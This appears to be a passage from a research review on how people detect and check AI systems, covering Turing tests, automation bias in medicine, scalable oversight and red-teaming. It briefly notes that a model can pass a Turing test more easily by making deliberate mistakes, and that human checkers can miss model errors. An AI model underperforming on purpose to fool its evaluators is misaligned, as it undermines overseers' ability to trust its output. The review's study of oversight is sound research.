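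Jones and Bergen explain the 73% by noting that interrogators compare witnesses with their own ideas of how people and machines behave. A machine can match their idea of a person better than a real person does. Even ELIZA won some games because interrogators thought an AI would not be so rude or sarcastic. The comparison was also slightly uneven, since GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a slangy 19-year-old and the human witnesses did not. With the same instructions, they might have done as well as GPT-4.5.

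Some knowledge of AI can make people worse at recognising it. An interrogator who has learned that chatbots write politely and spell correctly will often correctly identify a model that has not been given a persona, but will pick the wrong witness by the same reasoning when someone has told the model to be casual.

### What interrogators ask

Most interrogators did not set difficult tests, though they were free to. They made small talk, such as asking what the witness was doing that day, in 61% of the five-minute games. In half of the games, they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They asked directly whether the witness was human in 19%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. A game could include several of these strategies.

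Interrogators were most often right in games where they said something strange, such as typing random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model ignore its instructions. Both tactics were uncommon. Interrogators were least often right in games where they asked about the weather or human experiences. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily imitate descriptions of love or the wind on one's face because their training text is full of them.

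These figures don't show that strange remarks cause better judgments. A strange remark may push a model outside the kind of conversation it handles well, or skilled interrogators may be more likely to try one. Similarly, an interrogator who accuses a witness of being a bot may already have noticed signs that it is one. To find out whether a strategy works, researchers would have to assign it to interrogators at random.

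A question that helps interrogators identify an AI may also stop working when the models change. In 2023, asking about human experiences, using humour and switching to a language other than English were among the strategies associated with the highest accuracy. In the later experiment, asking about human experiences was among those associated with the lowest.

The undergraduates did better than the Prolific participants. They mistook GPT-4.5 with the persona for the human 69% of the time, compared with 76% for the Prolific participants. Students asked more questions about logic and maths, while Prolific participants asked more about emotions and taboo subjects. But students were more accurate with all but one of the strategies, so their choice of questions can't explain much of their advantage. The humans they talked to were fellow students, and knowing the same slang and lunch places may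 have helped them interpret the answers.

Neither self-reported knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently affected accuracy in the five-minute games, and neither predicted it in the 15-minute games. In the 2023 test, however, people who said they knew more about language models were more accurate (p = 0.012).

Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The 2023 analysis covered 4,730 games, so it could detect a weaker relationship. Its players were volunteers recruited through social media, who may have varied more in how much they knew about AI. Many of the 2023 AI witnesses also imitated humans poorly, and familiarity with a chatbot's usual style should help most when the model hardly disguises it. People who already know a lot about AI differ from others in many ways, so neither result shows what would happen if researchers taught interrogators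 more about it.

Practice may help more than general knowledge. The 2023 players became more accurate with both human and AI witnesses as they played more games. If they had only become more likely to answer "AI", their accuracy with human witnesses would have fallen. This is some evidence that they got better at telling humans from AI, though keen players may have kept learning about AI outside the game.

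### Asking the questions and reading the answers

If people probe well, those who choose the questions should judge better than those who only read the conversation afterwards. Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, tested this with students from one university. In the live part, 111 students played 616 two-party games. Another 50 students each read 50 of the transcripts and gave their own verdicts.

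The live interrogators were right 64% of the time and the readers 60%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The reported test statistic implies an interval from roughly 5 points worse to 13 points better for the live interrogators, so a useful advantage is still possible.

Always answering "AI" would also have been right 64% of the time, since 395 of the 616 games had an AI witness. But the separate error rates show that the students could tell people and machines apart to some extent.

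| Judges | AI witnesses called AI | Human witnesses called AI | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live interrogators | 60% | 29% | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Transcript readers | 53% | 27% | 0.69 | 0.27 |

The live interrogators labelled more AI witnesses as AI than the readers did, but also slightly more humans. Part of their advantage with AI witnesses therefore came from being more willing to answer "AI", and the gap in sensitivity is small. Unlike the readers, they could also see how long each reply took.

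Rathi and colleagues had expected live interrogators to benefit from following up on suspicious answers. An earlier study by the same group had found a gap of about 16 points between interrogators and readers, but the two groups came from different populations. When both came from the same population, most of the gap disappeared.

Live interrogators gained little from choosing their own questions, but good questions may still be useful. The readers saw the answers to these same questions, so a clever question could help both groups equally. To measure the value of the questions, researchers would need to compare these transcripts with conversations in which every interrogator asked the same questions or drew them at random.

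The conversations can contain signs of AI that people miss. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave 557 pairs of conversations from the three-party experiment to automated judges. The original interrogators had judged 54.6% of these pairs correctly. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 judged 77.9% correctly, and GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, 89.4%.

GPTZero bases its verdicts on statistical patterns in the wording that a human reader may be unable to see, so its success doesn't mean that the interrogators asked revealing questions. Claude's results are more like people's. When the AI witness had the persona of a slangy young person, Claude's accuracy fell from 96% to 59% and the interrogators' fell from 69% to 40%. Claude was newer than the models it judged and may have seen text from them in training.

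### People mistaken for machines

Interrogators in Turing tests often mistake people for machines, an error that Warwick and Shah call the "confederate effect". In a two-party test, this error is a false alarm. Interrogators called 34% of the human witnesses AI in the 2023 test, and 29% in the live games that Rathi and colleagues studied. The figure was 27% in a much larger public game by Jannai and colleagues, which Jones and Bergen summarise.

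Small details can sway judges. In one of Rathi's transcripts, a judge was completely confident that a human witness was an AI, partly because the witness had mentioned taking chips and guacamole to a Thanksgiving party for friends. Another judge was just as certain that a GPT-4o witness was human because it had used texting abbreviations such as "hbu".

With a forced choice, researchers can't separately measure how often judges mistake people for machines. The Royal Society judges could mark each witness as human, machine or "unsure", so they could call both human or both machines. This lets researchers count false alarms separately, but it also lets a general leaning towards "AI" affect the results, which a forced choice prevents.

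In the three-party experiment, some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who judged a witness to be human because the witness lacked knowledge or made an error. Someone checking a chatbot's medical advice would count the same error against the chatbot. Skill in a Turing test may therefore not carry over to finding faults, and a model can do better in the test by making deliberate mistakes that make its answers worse.

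### Telling only some people about their chat partner

Every interrogator in these Turing tests knew to look for an AI, so the tests show how well people do when alerted, but not how much of that performance comes from the alert. Researchers can't add a fully informed group either, because telling interrogators which witness is the AI gives away the answer. Other experiments vary what people are told about a chat partner, but they measure behaviour in the conversation rather than the accuracy of a verdict.

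In *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, Corti and Gillespie (2016) had people talk with Cleverbot, a chatbot that often gave strange replies. They told only some participants beforehand that a chatbot would produce the words. Some participants read the replies on a screen, while others heard them from a person across the table who repeated them from an earpiece.

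The researchers recorded *repairs*, which are attempts to clear up a misunderstanding. If someone mentions moving to York and the reply is about New York, saying "No, the one in England" is a repair. Participants were less likely to attempt repairs when they knew that a chatbot was producing the words, and also when they read the words on a screen. The London School of Economics's *Altercations with A.I. or correcting a chat bot* reports that the person's presence made no difference, but the paper's abstract describes an effect of both knowing about the chatbot and reading from a screen.

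Repairs are a modest kind of probing because they test whether a partner can recover from a mistake. People who knew about the chatbot made fewer repairs, so by this measure they probed less. A listener wants an explanation when a person gives a strange answer, but knowing that a chatbot produced it may seem explanation enough. The informed participants may still have noticed just as many misunderstandings and thought them not worth correcting, and a count of repairs can't distinguish this from missing them. People may also correct current chatbots more often than they corrected Cleverbot, because current chatbots are much better at using a correction.

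A label also reduced people's effort in a more recent experiment. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), German students exchanged answers to eight personal questions, such as what they valued most in a friendship. The partner's answers were prewritten, some by people and some by a language model. The comparison of labels covered 334 students, some of whom believed they were chatting with a person and others with an AI.

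Students who believed their partner was an AI wrote answers about 8% shorter than those who believed it was human, and they felt less close to the partner afterwards (3.72 compared with 4.17 on a nine-point scale). They revealed about as much of themselves, judging by the share of words about emotions, social life and the self. Students could not probe their partner, because the questions were fixed and the partner's answers could not change. Every student also saw a label, so the human label may have encouraged longer answers.

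Expectations about an AI's motives can change the conversation itself. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) told all participants that they would talk to an AI, but described its motives differently. According to Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot*, the 300 participants heard either that the AI was caring, that it was manipulative and wanted to sell them something, or that it had no motives. They then talked with it for 10 to 30 minutes and judged whether it was a good mental health companion.

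Most participants reported the kind of experience that the description had led them to expect. Those who expected a caring AI also wrote more positively, and the GPT-3 chatbot replied more positively in turn. Those who expected manipulation wrote more negatively and received more negative replies. The expectations had no such effect on the other half of the participants, who talked with ELIZA.

The participants' messages became colder, but that didn't make them a better test. Someone who suspects manipulation could ask the AI whether it earns money from its recommendations, or turn down an offer to see whether it keeps pushing. Curt replies to curt messages are not evidence of a hidden motive, although they may feel like confirmation.

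Live experiments are harder to interpret than experiments in which everyone judges the same finished essay, because the label can change what people write, and their messages change what the AI writes back. If informed evaluators find more errors, they may be sharper, or their questions may have led the system to make more errors. Either could be useful to someone testing the system, but only sharper judgment would help the evaluator spot errors in someone else's conversation.

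### Questions that could prove a suspicion wrong

Knowing or suspecting that a partner is an AI gives an evaluator a hypothesis to test. Confirmation bias can then affect the choice of questions as well as the reading of the answers. Rathi and colleagues describe a strategic question as one that a person and a machine would probably answer differently. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds of AI after the answer = odds of AI before × P(answer if AI) / P(answer if human)

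The last part is the probability that an AI would give this answer, divided by the probability that a person would. If the two probabilities are about equal, the answer should hardly change the evaluator's mind.

Suppose an interrogator thinks a witness is equally likely to be an AI or a person, and asks what being in love feels like. If 80% of AI witnesses and 75% of people would give a warm, coherent answer, getting one raises the probability that the witness is an AI from 50% to only 52%. A suspicious interrogator might still call that answer "too polished", and might have called a clumsy one "robotic". The answer provides little evidence that could correct a mistaken suspicion, even though the question seems probing.

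Now suppose the interrogator asks for the year of the Treaty of Nerchinsk, a border agreement between Russia and China, and that 90% of AI witnesses but only 5% of people would answer correctly. A correct answer (1689) raises the probability that the witness is an AI to about 95%, while "no idea" lowers it to about 10%. The interrogator expects an AI to know the date, but asking a question that fits one's suspicion isn't biased. This question is a good one because a person would probably answer it differently.

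Asking for the date of something is less useful if someone has prepared the model for such questions. The most successful prompt in the 2023 test told GPT-4 that it did not know much and should freely admit this. If only 10% of AI witnesses prompted this way gave the correct date, an answer of "no idea" would leave the probability that the witness is an AI at about 49%, so an interrogator who took that answer as proof of a human would be easy to fool.

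The Turing-test transcripts can't show how often interrogators choose questions in a biased way. Researchers collected verdicts and confidence ratings only at the end of each game, so they don't know what an interrogator believed when asking a particular question. An interrogator who makes small talk may have already reached a verdict or may not know what else to ask.

The same reasoning applies when evaluators know they are talking to an AI and are looking for faults. A tester who suspects that a medical chatbot agrees with whatever users tell it learns little by stating a correct dose and asking whether it is right, because a knowledgeable chatbot and one that merely agrees would both say yes. Stating a wrong dose would distinguish the two, but a tester who has heard only that the partner is an AI may never think to try it.

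## Automation bias: checking a system believed to be competent

Someone who believes a medical chatbot is nearly always right has little reason to look for its mistakes. In most experiments on automation bias, all participants know the output comes from an AI. Researchers vary how good participants think the AI is, how much work it takes to check or correct it, or how it presents its advice. These experiments therefore can't measure the effect of learning that the subject is an AI, but they show how people who already know this handle its errors.

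### How a wrong answer gets through

Suppose a radiologist reads scans with software that has been right about the last fifty. The radiologist expects it to be right again and so searches the next image less thoroughly. The software's verdict also becomes an anchor, a starting point that pulls later judgments towards it. The radiologist asks whether anything in the image rules the verdict out, rather than what the image shows. If the software is wrong, the radiologist may have barely looked at the part of the image that contains the evidence, or may think the evidence is too weak to overturn the verdict.

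Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an *error of omission*, a radiologist using detection software misses a tumour because the software did not flag it. In an *error of commission*, the radiologist follows a wrong recommendation, for example by calling back a healthy patient because the software flagged a harmless shadow.

Patterson and Kunar tested for both kinds of error in *The message matters* (2024). Participants without medical expertise looked for cancers in 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained one. A computer aid flagged 20 of the cancers but also 90 of the 270 healthy images. Participants relied on the aid too much, missing more cancers when it failed to flag them and raising more false alarms when it flagged healthy images.

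Not all the errors on images where the aid failed are due to automation bias, though, because some reliance on the aid was reasonable. The chance that an image showed a cancer was 10% overall, 18% if the aid flagged it (20 of 110 images) and about 5% if it didn't (10 of 190). Someone who knew these figures would rightly want more evidence before reporting a cancer that the aid had not flagged, and would miss a few more cancers as a result.

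Wrong advice can mislead experts too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing an AI's suggested rating. Inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because these figures compare wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice, the drops include both the harm of a wrong suggestion and the loss of a helpful one.

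People also follow wrong advice from other people. The same paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as AI advice. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate under either label. Hiding that advice comes from an AI may therefore do little to stop people from anchoring on it.

Researchers can isolate the harm done by wrong advice by recording people's judgments before showing them the advice. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) did this with 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images. Wrong advice overturned correct first estimates at a rate of 7%, although the experts did better overall with the AI. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent,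 but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also reports a rate of about 7% and concludes that automation bias was not the main bias.

That measure leaves out cases where the expert was already wrong. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a study of pathologists in which the AI sometimes made the same mistake as the pathologist and so reinforced it, an effect called "false confirmation".

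The harm in practice also depends on how often the AI is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and only 12 readings met the strict definition of harm from adopting its error. Dratsch and colleagues, by contrast, gave wrong suggestions in 12 of 40 cases. Their experiment shows how radiologists respond to AI errors, but not how many patients would be harmed by a system that rarely makes them.

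### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Checking is hardest when the AI knows more than the evaluator. Researchers in *scalable oversight* look for ways people can still supervise such systems. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation of Lojban, an invented language. Most participants could not have relied on what they already knew about these subjects.

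Participants first estimated the probability that each answer was right. They then read an answer from the language model GPT-4, which the researchers had described as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and estimated again. Half also received research suggestions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

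GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants' final answers were 73% correct with its suggestions and 74% correct without them. After roughly 16 hours of research each, participants did no better than if they had copied all of GPT-4's answers.

When GPT-4 was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after reading it, and researching the answer made them even more confident. Many counted not finding contradicting information as support. One participant, who had found nothing that specifically disputed a wrong answer, wrote: "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

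When an evaluator researches an answer and finds nothing that contradicts it, that is some evidence that the answer is right. Suppose an evaluator thinks an answer is 75% likely to be right, and that research would expose one wrong answer in five and never cast doubt on a right one. Research that turns up nothing should then raise the evaluator's confidence to 79%. Even a careful evaluator would therefore become slightly more confident in most wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise they found to confirmation bias, which is plausible, but nobody in their experiment researched a question without first seeing GPT-4's answer. The research also helped somewhat, because participants moved less towards GPT-4's wrong answers than towards its right ones.

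The suggestions did not help because many were poor. Experts reviewed the six suggestions for each of the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, and judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Participants given suggestions moved as far towards GPT-4's wrong answers as those without them, and less far towards its right answers.

Recchia and colleagues say that their null result applies only to the simple methods they tested and reveals little about scalable oversight in general. They did not test debates with several rounds, for example, and expert judges might do better than lay people. Every question also had only two possible answers.

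An earlier experiment, in which 192 people chatted freely with a language model, suggests one way to reduce anchoring on the model's answer. The model alone was right 75% of the time, people who used it 69%, and those who first read its arguments for both possible answers 73%. In a longer preprint, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report that seeing both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong but gave no overall advantage.

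### "Answer if I know, otherwise defer"

Bowman and colleagues had earlier reported more encouraging results. In their experiment, people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than either unaided people or the model alone. Participants mentioned strategies such as cross-examining the model, which suggested that they were finding its mistakes.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and suggest a simpler explanation for some of the gain, which is that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. On factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They did best when they did not consult the model. But people may also talk longer about harder questions, so this pattern doesn't prove that they used this strategy.

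Results from a second task fit the explanation. Participants had five minutes to answer questions about stories too long to read in that time, so they could not have known many answers in advance. On this task, Recchia and colleagues found no significant relationship between conversation length and accuracy.

An invented example shows how a person can outscore a model without really checking its answers. The person knows the answers to 20 of 100 questions, and the model gets 75 right, with its errors spread evenly. The person answers those 20 correctly and copies the model's answers to the other 80, of which 60 are right. The combined score is 80, higher than either would get alone. The person has corrected five of the model's errors, but only on questions they could already answer.

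Now suppose a better model makes only five errors, all on questions the person can't answer. The same strategy scores 95, but the model would have scored 95 by itself, and the person catches none of its errors. Someone who looked only at the combined score would see it rise from 80 to 95 and might conclude that the oversight had improved.

### Sceptical checkers and the cost of reporting an error

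How closely people check an AI's work may depend on what they already thought of AI. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", where "Scope 3" is a category of indirect emissions. Workers marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the statements themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

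Of the 2,784 workers, 1,230 had completed a survey on their attitudes to AI about a week earlier. Those with less favourable attitudes accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A low opinion of AI may therefore help people find faults, even though it can also lower their ratings of identical work.

But four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, so flagging figures readily helped people score well. Suppose sceptics flag 70% of wrong figures and 35% of correct ones, while people who like AI flag 60% and 25%. Both groups separate wrong figures from correct ones about equally well (d' of about 0.9). With four wrong figures in seven, the sceptics would be right 68% of the time and the others 66%. If only one figure in ten were wrong, the sceptics would be right 65.5% of the time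 and the others 73.5%. The sceptics in the study also rejected more correct figures, so their advantage might disappear or reverse with a more reliable AI. Because the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, something else about the sceptics may explain their results.

Beck and colleagues randomly assigned half of the workers to find and type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect, while the others only had to mark it. Those who had to supply the value flagged fewer figures and let more errors through. Flagging a figure meant extra work, so accepting it became more attractive when they were unsure.

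They also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other workers, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. The extra work made them less ready to reject a figure (a higher criterion, in signal detection terms) without making them noticeably worse at telling wrong figures from correct ones. That would still be a problem where missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct those that the first group flags.

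The AI's first three figures were all wrong for half of the workers and all correct for the rest, but this made no meaningful difference to how carefully they judged the next seven. Perhaps they already had firm beliefs about AI or judged each figure on its own merits, and some may not have noticed the early errors. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers had no meaningful effect either.

The kind of error mattered much more. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that they could spot only by understanding the rules about which emissions count, even though the rules were on the screen. More effort may not help much if the evaluator doesn't understand what would make an answer wrong.

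### Physicians who trust AI too much or too little

General training in AI doesn't prevent physicians from following bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the physicians could see the original recommendations. The other half could see versions in which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six patients.

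Physicians with the original recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The statistically adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the flawed advice affected only the three patients it concerned, it lowered physicians' scores on those patients by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

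The trial had no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the training reduced the harm. It also had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so some of the difference may come from losing good advice on three patients.

Danish physicians in another experiment relied too little on an AI. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, asked 372 primary care physicians to estimate how likely fictitious patients were to have a urinary tract infection. The physicians then revised their estimates after receiving another piece of evidence. The researchers presented it to some as an AI tool's prediction and to others as the result of a dipstick, a common urine test. They also told the physicians how accurate the evidence was, which was the same for both.

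Physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick, and about a third largely ignored the AI. Many said they did not know how the AI turned patient data into a prediction or whether it was biased. Physicians who used it more tended to recognise that it drew on more data than they had.

The physicians reacted too little mainly when the AI predicted no infection. A negative dipstick result is more informative than a positive one. According to published figures, the dipstick is positive for 81% of infected patients (its sensitivity) and negative for 58% of uninfected ones (its specificity). If an infection is 50% likely beforehand, a positive result raises this to 66%, while a negative result lowers it to 25%. The physicians allowed for this difference with the dipstick, but they treated positive and negative AI predictions as equally informative. As a result,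 they prescribed more antibiotics after a negative AI prediction than after a negative dipstick.

The study compared a new, hypothetical AI tool with a test the physicians already knew well. They might have been just as wary of an unfamiliar laboratory test, so the 41% can't be attributed solely to the word "AI".

The Danish and Pakistani results are compatible, because physicians who give an AI only 59% of the weight they would give a familiar test will still move toward the wrong answer when the AI is wrong. The Pakistani trial measured the damage done by bad advice, while the Danish experiment measured how much physicians used evidence of known accuracy. The advice also differed in form, since ChatGPT can explain a diagnosis in fluent prose and the Danish tool gave only a positive or negative prediction.

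Explanations don't reliably protect people from an AI's wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which a systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of its recommendations did not eliminate the effect. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians sometimes trusted wrong outputs and distrusted correct ones, but they did so less often with an AI that used tools and showed its steps than with one that only reasoned.

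### Less effort, but too little weight on the AI

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people can put in less effort when an AI is confident and still give its opinion too little weight, so less checking does not necessarily mean more trust. The researchers asked 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each statement appeared with an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true, which the researchers had calibrated so that about 80% of the statements with an estimate of 80% were true. Participants could also search the internet.

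Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by always following the AI. They improved on the AI when it was unsure, getting 62% right when its estimate was 50%. But when the estimate was below about 33% or above about 69%, they would have done better to follow it. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its estimate was 50%.

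Agarwal and colleagues attribute the combination to participants' overconfidence in what they knew or had found out for themselves. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting participants to weight the AI's estimates properly would raise it by only 0.1 points. The reduced effort did little damage because it made judging correctly from their own evidence only slightly harder for participants. These estimates depend on a model that assumes everyone combines evidence in the same way.

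A simple version of such a model is:

log odds of the final judgment = b × log odds from the AI + c × log odds from one's own evidence

An ideal reasoner gives the AI's estimate and their own evidence a weight of 1 each, if the two are independent and a statement is equally likely to be true or false beforehand. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that their online participants gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence a weight of 1.6. An earlier study of professional radiologists had estimated weights of 0.26 for the AI and 0.87 for their own evidence. With these weights, an AI estimate of 90%, taken alone, would make the online participants 85% sure and the radiologists 64% sure. Personal evidence that justified 70% confidence, taken alone, would make the online participants 80% sure and the radiologists 68% sure.

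Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may judge their own ability well but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. The Danish results fit this idea, and Medical Economics reports that highly trained experts are especially likely to override algorithms, even after being told the algorithms are more accurate. But professionals don't always resist advice, since teachers in the grading experiment described earlier corrected a harsh mark less when they believed software had proposed it.

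In a second experiment with 2,000 people, Agarwal and colleagues compared five ways of dividing the work.

| Who decides | What people see from the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | No estimate for individual statements | 68.9% |
| People | Its exact estimate | 72.3% |
| People | One of three estimates (low, middle or high) | 72.5% |
| The AI when confident, people otherwise | No estimate for individual statements | 74.7% |
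| The AI when confident, people otherwise | Its exact estimate | 74.9% |

People did better with the AI's estimates than without them, but results were better still when the AI decided the cases where its confidence was high. The case for letting the AI decide is stronger with newer models. Estimated accuracy for GPT-5.6 Sol with web search is 86.4% if it decides alone, but 83.0% if people see its estimates and make every decision themselves. These figures treat all errors as equally serious, so they don't show whether human checking is worthwhile when a rare mistake could be disastrous.

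### Telling people how often an AI is wrong, and where

Vague statements that an AI can make mistakes seem to offer little protection. Recchia and colleagues gave participants such a statement, but the participants still became more confident in wrong answers. An error rate is more informative because evaluators can use it to set their criterion, or how suspicious to be in general, but it doesn't show them which answers are wrong.

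Telling people that a system is less accurate may encourage them to check more thoroughly. Patterson and Kunar describe an earlier experiment by Kunar and Watson in which people who were told that a cancer-detection aid was less accurate relied on it less and searched the images more thoroughly.

Making each message sound less certain did not have the same benefit. In Patterson and Kunar's own experiments, the aid displayed either "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". Participants missed fewer cancers when the message was definite and appeared only on suspicious images. Even "likely" greatly overstated the chance of cancer, since only 18% of the flagged images contained one. The researchers told participants that the aid was sometimes wrong, but not how often, so participants could not correct for the exaggeration.

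People don't always use accurate figures properly. The Danish physicians knew how accurate the AI was and still gave its negative predictions too little weight. They already had practice interpreting dipstick results, and may have needed the same with the AI's.

Agarwal's participants received more specific information, because the AI's estimate showed how reliable it was on each statement. This can help people focus on the doubtful cases, which an overall error rate can't do. Showing one of only three possible estimates worked about as well as showing exact ones, so the information doesn't have to be very detailed. But the estimate also told participants which answer the AI favoured. No group saw that answer without a probability, so it is unclear how much of the 3.4-point gain came from knowing how reliable the answer was.

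The emissions workers missed most of the errors that broke the rules about which emissions count. More of them might have checked for violations of a particular rule if they had been warned that the AI often broke it, although the warning would also have had to explain the rule to those who did not understand it. Beck and colleagues did not test such a warning.

In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's research suggestions were also specific, but most did not lead towards its actual errors. Hints based on errors that testers have already found in a system should be more useful, but they could still make evaluators overlook other kinds of error. A fair test would therefore include planted errors that the hints don't mention and correct answers that look like the errors the hints describe.

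## Evidence from practice: red teams, blinded comparisons and undisclosed AI

When companies test AI systems before release, the testers know that the target is an AI and what it is for, and they usually get detailed hints about which harms to look for. In other evaluations, graders compare answers without knowing which source produced which, and sometimes people read AI-written text without being told that an AI wrote it. These practices roughly correspond to the informed, alerted and blind evaluators in the experiments described so far.

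Nobody assigned people to these practices at random. A red team knows it is testing an AI, but it also differs from the readers of an online forum in skill, time and goals, so a difference in results can't be attributed to that knowledge alone. These practices can still show what is possible, such as whether informed testers raise many false alarms or whether AI text can go months without comment.

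### What red teams know

A *red team* tries to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. The practice comes from cybersecurity, and its meaning for AI is still unsettled. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, warn that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team works. The team starts from the harm a product could do, given what the underlying model can do and where people will use it. The same model needs different tests for summarising patients' records than for helping people write stories. The team then works backwards to how that harm could happen. Its members play ordinary users as well as attackers, for example by talking to a chatbot as someone in distress. Bullwinkel and colleagues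 think a harmful reply is probably worse when an ordinary user can trigger it by accident.

These testers therefore know much more about the target than that it is an AI, and some of what they know points them to weaknesses peculiar to AI. In one model that accepted both text and images, they found that the safeguards were much weaker for images. But a tester who knew only that the target was an AI might spend all their time on the model and miss ordinary security holes. In a product that processed video, the team found one in an outdated software component unrelated to the AI model.

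A reply that looks harmful still has to be confirmed, because language models vary their answers and a prompt that causes a harmful reply once may not do so again. To check an image generator for gender bias, the Microsoft team sent it each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Software can score simple matters such as hate speech, but the team relies on experts to judge content in fields such as medicine. Even after a reply is confirmed, it remains unclear how often the failure would happen, what caused it and sometimes whether it counts as harm.

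Bullwinkel and colleagues offer eight lessons and five case studies from more than 80 operations. They give no overall failure rate and describe no comparison products known to be sound, so their account can't show how often the team suspects faults that aren't there.

### Why a count of failures says little

Suppose red team A makes 1,000 attempts on one chatbot and reports 40 failures, of which experts confirm 10. Red team B makes 50 attempts on another chatbot and reports 12 failures, of which experts also confirm 10. The confirmed failure rates are 1% and 20%, so the chatbot with fewer reported failures failed 20 times as often per attempt. Severity could reverse the comparison again if team A's ten confirmed failures include dangerous medical advice and team B's are all rude remarks.

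The number of attempts matters most for rare failures. If each attempt has a probability p of causing a failure, the chance of seeing at least one in n attempts is:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts has a 5% chance of appearing at least once in 50 attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000. A short test that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence. After n attempts without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so 50 attempts without a failure are compatible with a rate of up to about 6%.

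Both calculations assume independent attempts of the same kind. Red teamers change their approach after each reply, so the rate at which they find failures doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter them.

Some accounts give the number of attempts. NORC, a US research organisation, reports that it tested an AI tool called THIA with 28 prompts on safety, reliability and suitability for different audiences. The testers came from outside the project team, so they should have been less motivated to find the tool sound.

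### Two sets of instructions for the same applications

In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a pilot evaluation called ARIA, in which some people tried to break AI applications and others simply used them. Five organisations submitted seven applications, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Each application discussed television series without spoilers, planned meals or planned trips.

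*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a red-teaming event that was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. The event was meant to address the criticism that companies' own red teams are "not sufficiently blinded" and rely too much on the developer's list of harms. Public recruitment can bring in people with other ideas about harm, but it doesn't make them blinded evaluators.

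In its published instructions, NIST (2025) told red teamers which rules, or *guardrails*, to break and gave examples of success, such as a recipe containing an ingredient the user is allergic to. It told field testers to use the applications for their own purposes, such as planning a meal they might cook. Both groups knew they were dealing with an AI, so the main difference in their instructions was the goal.

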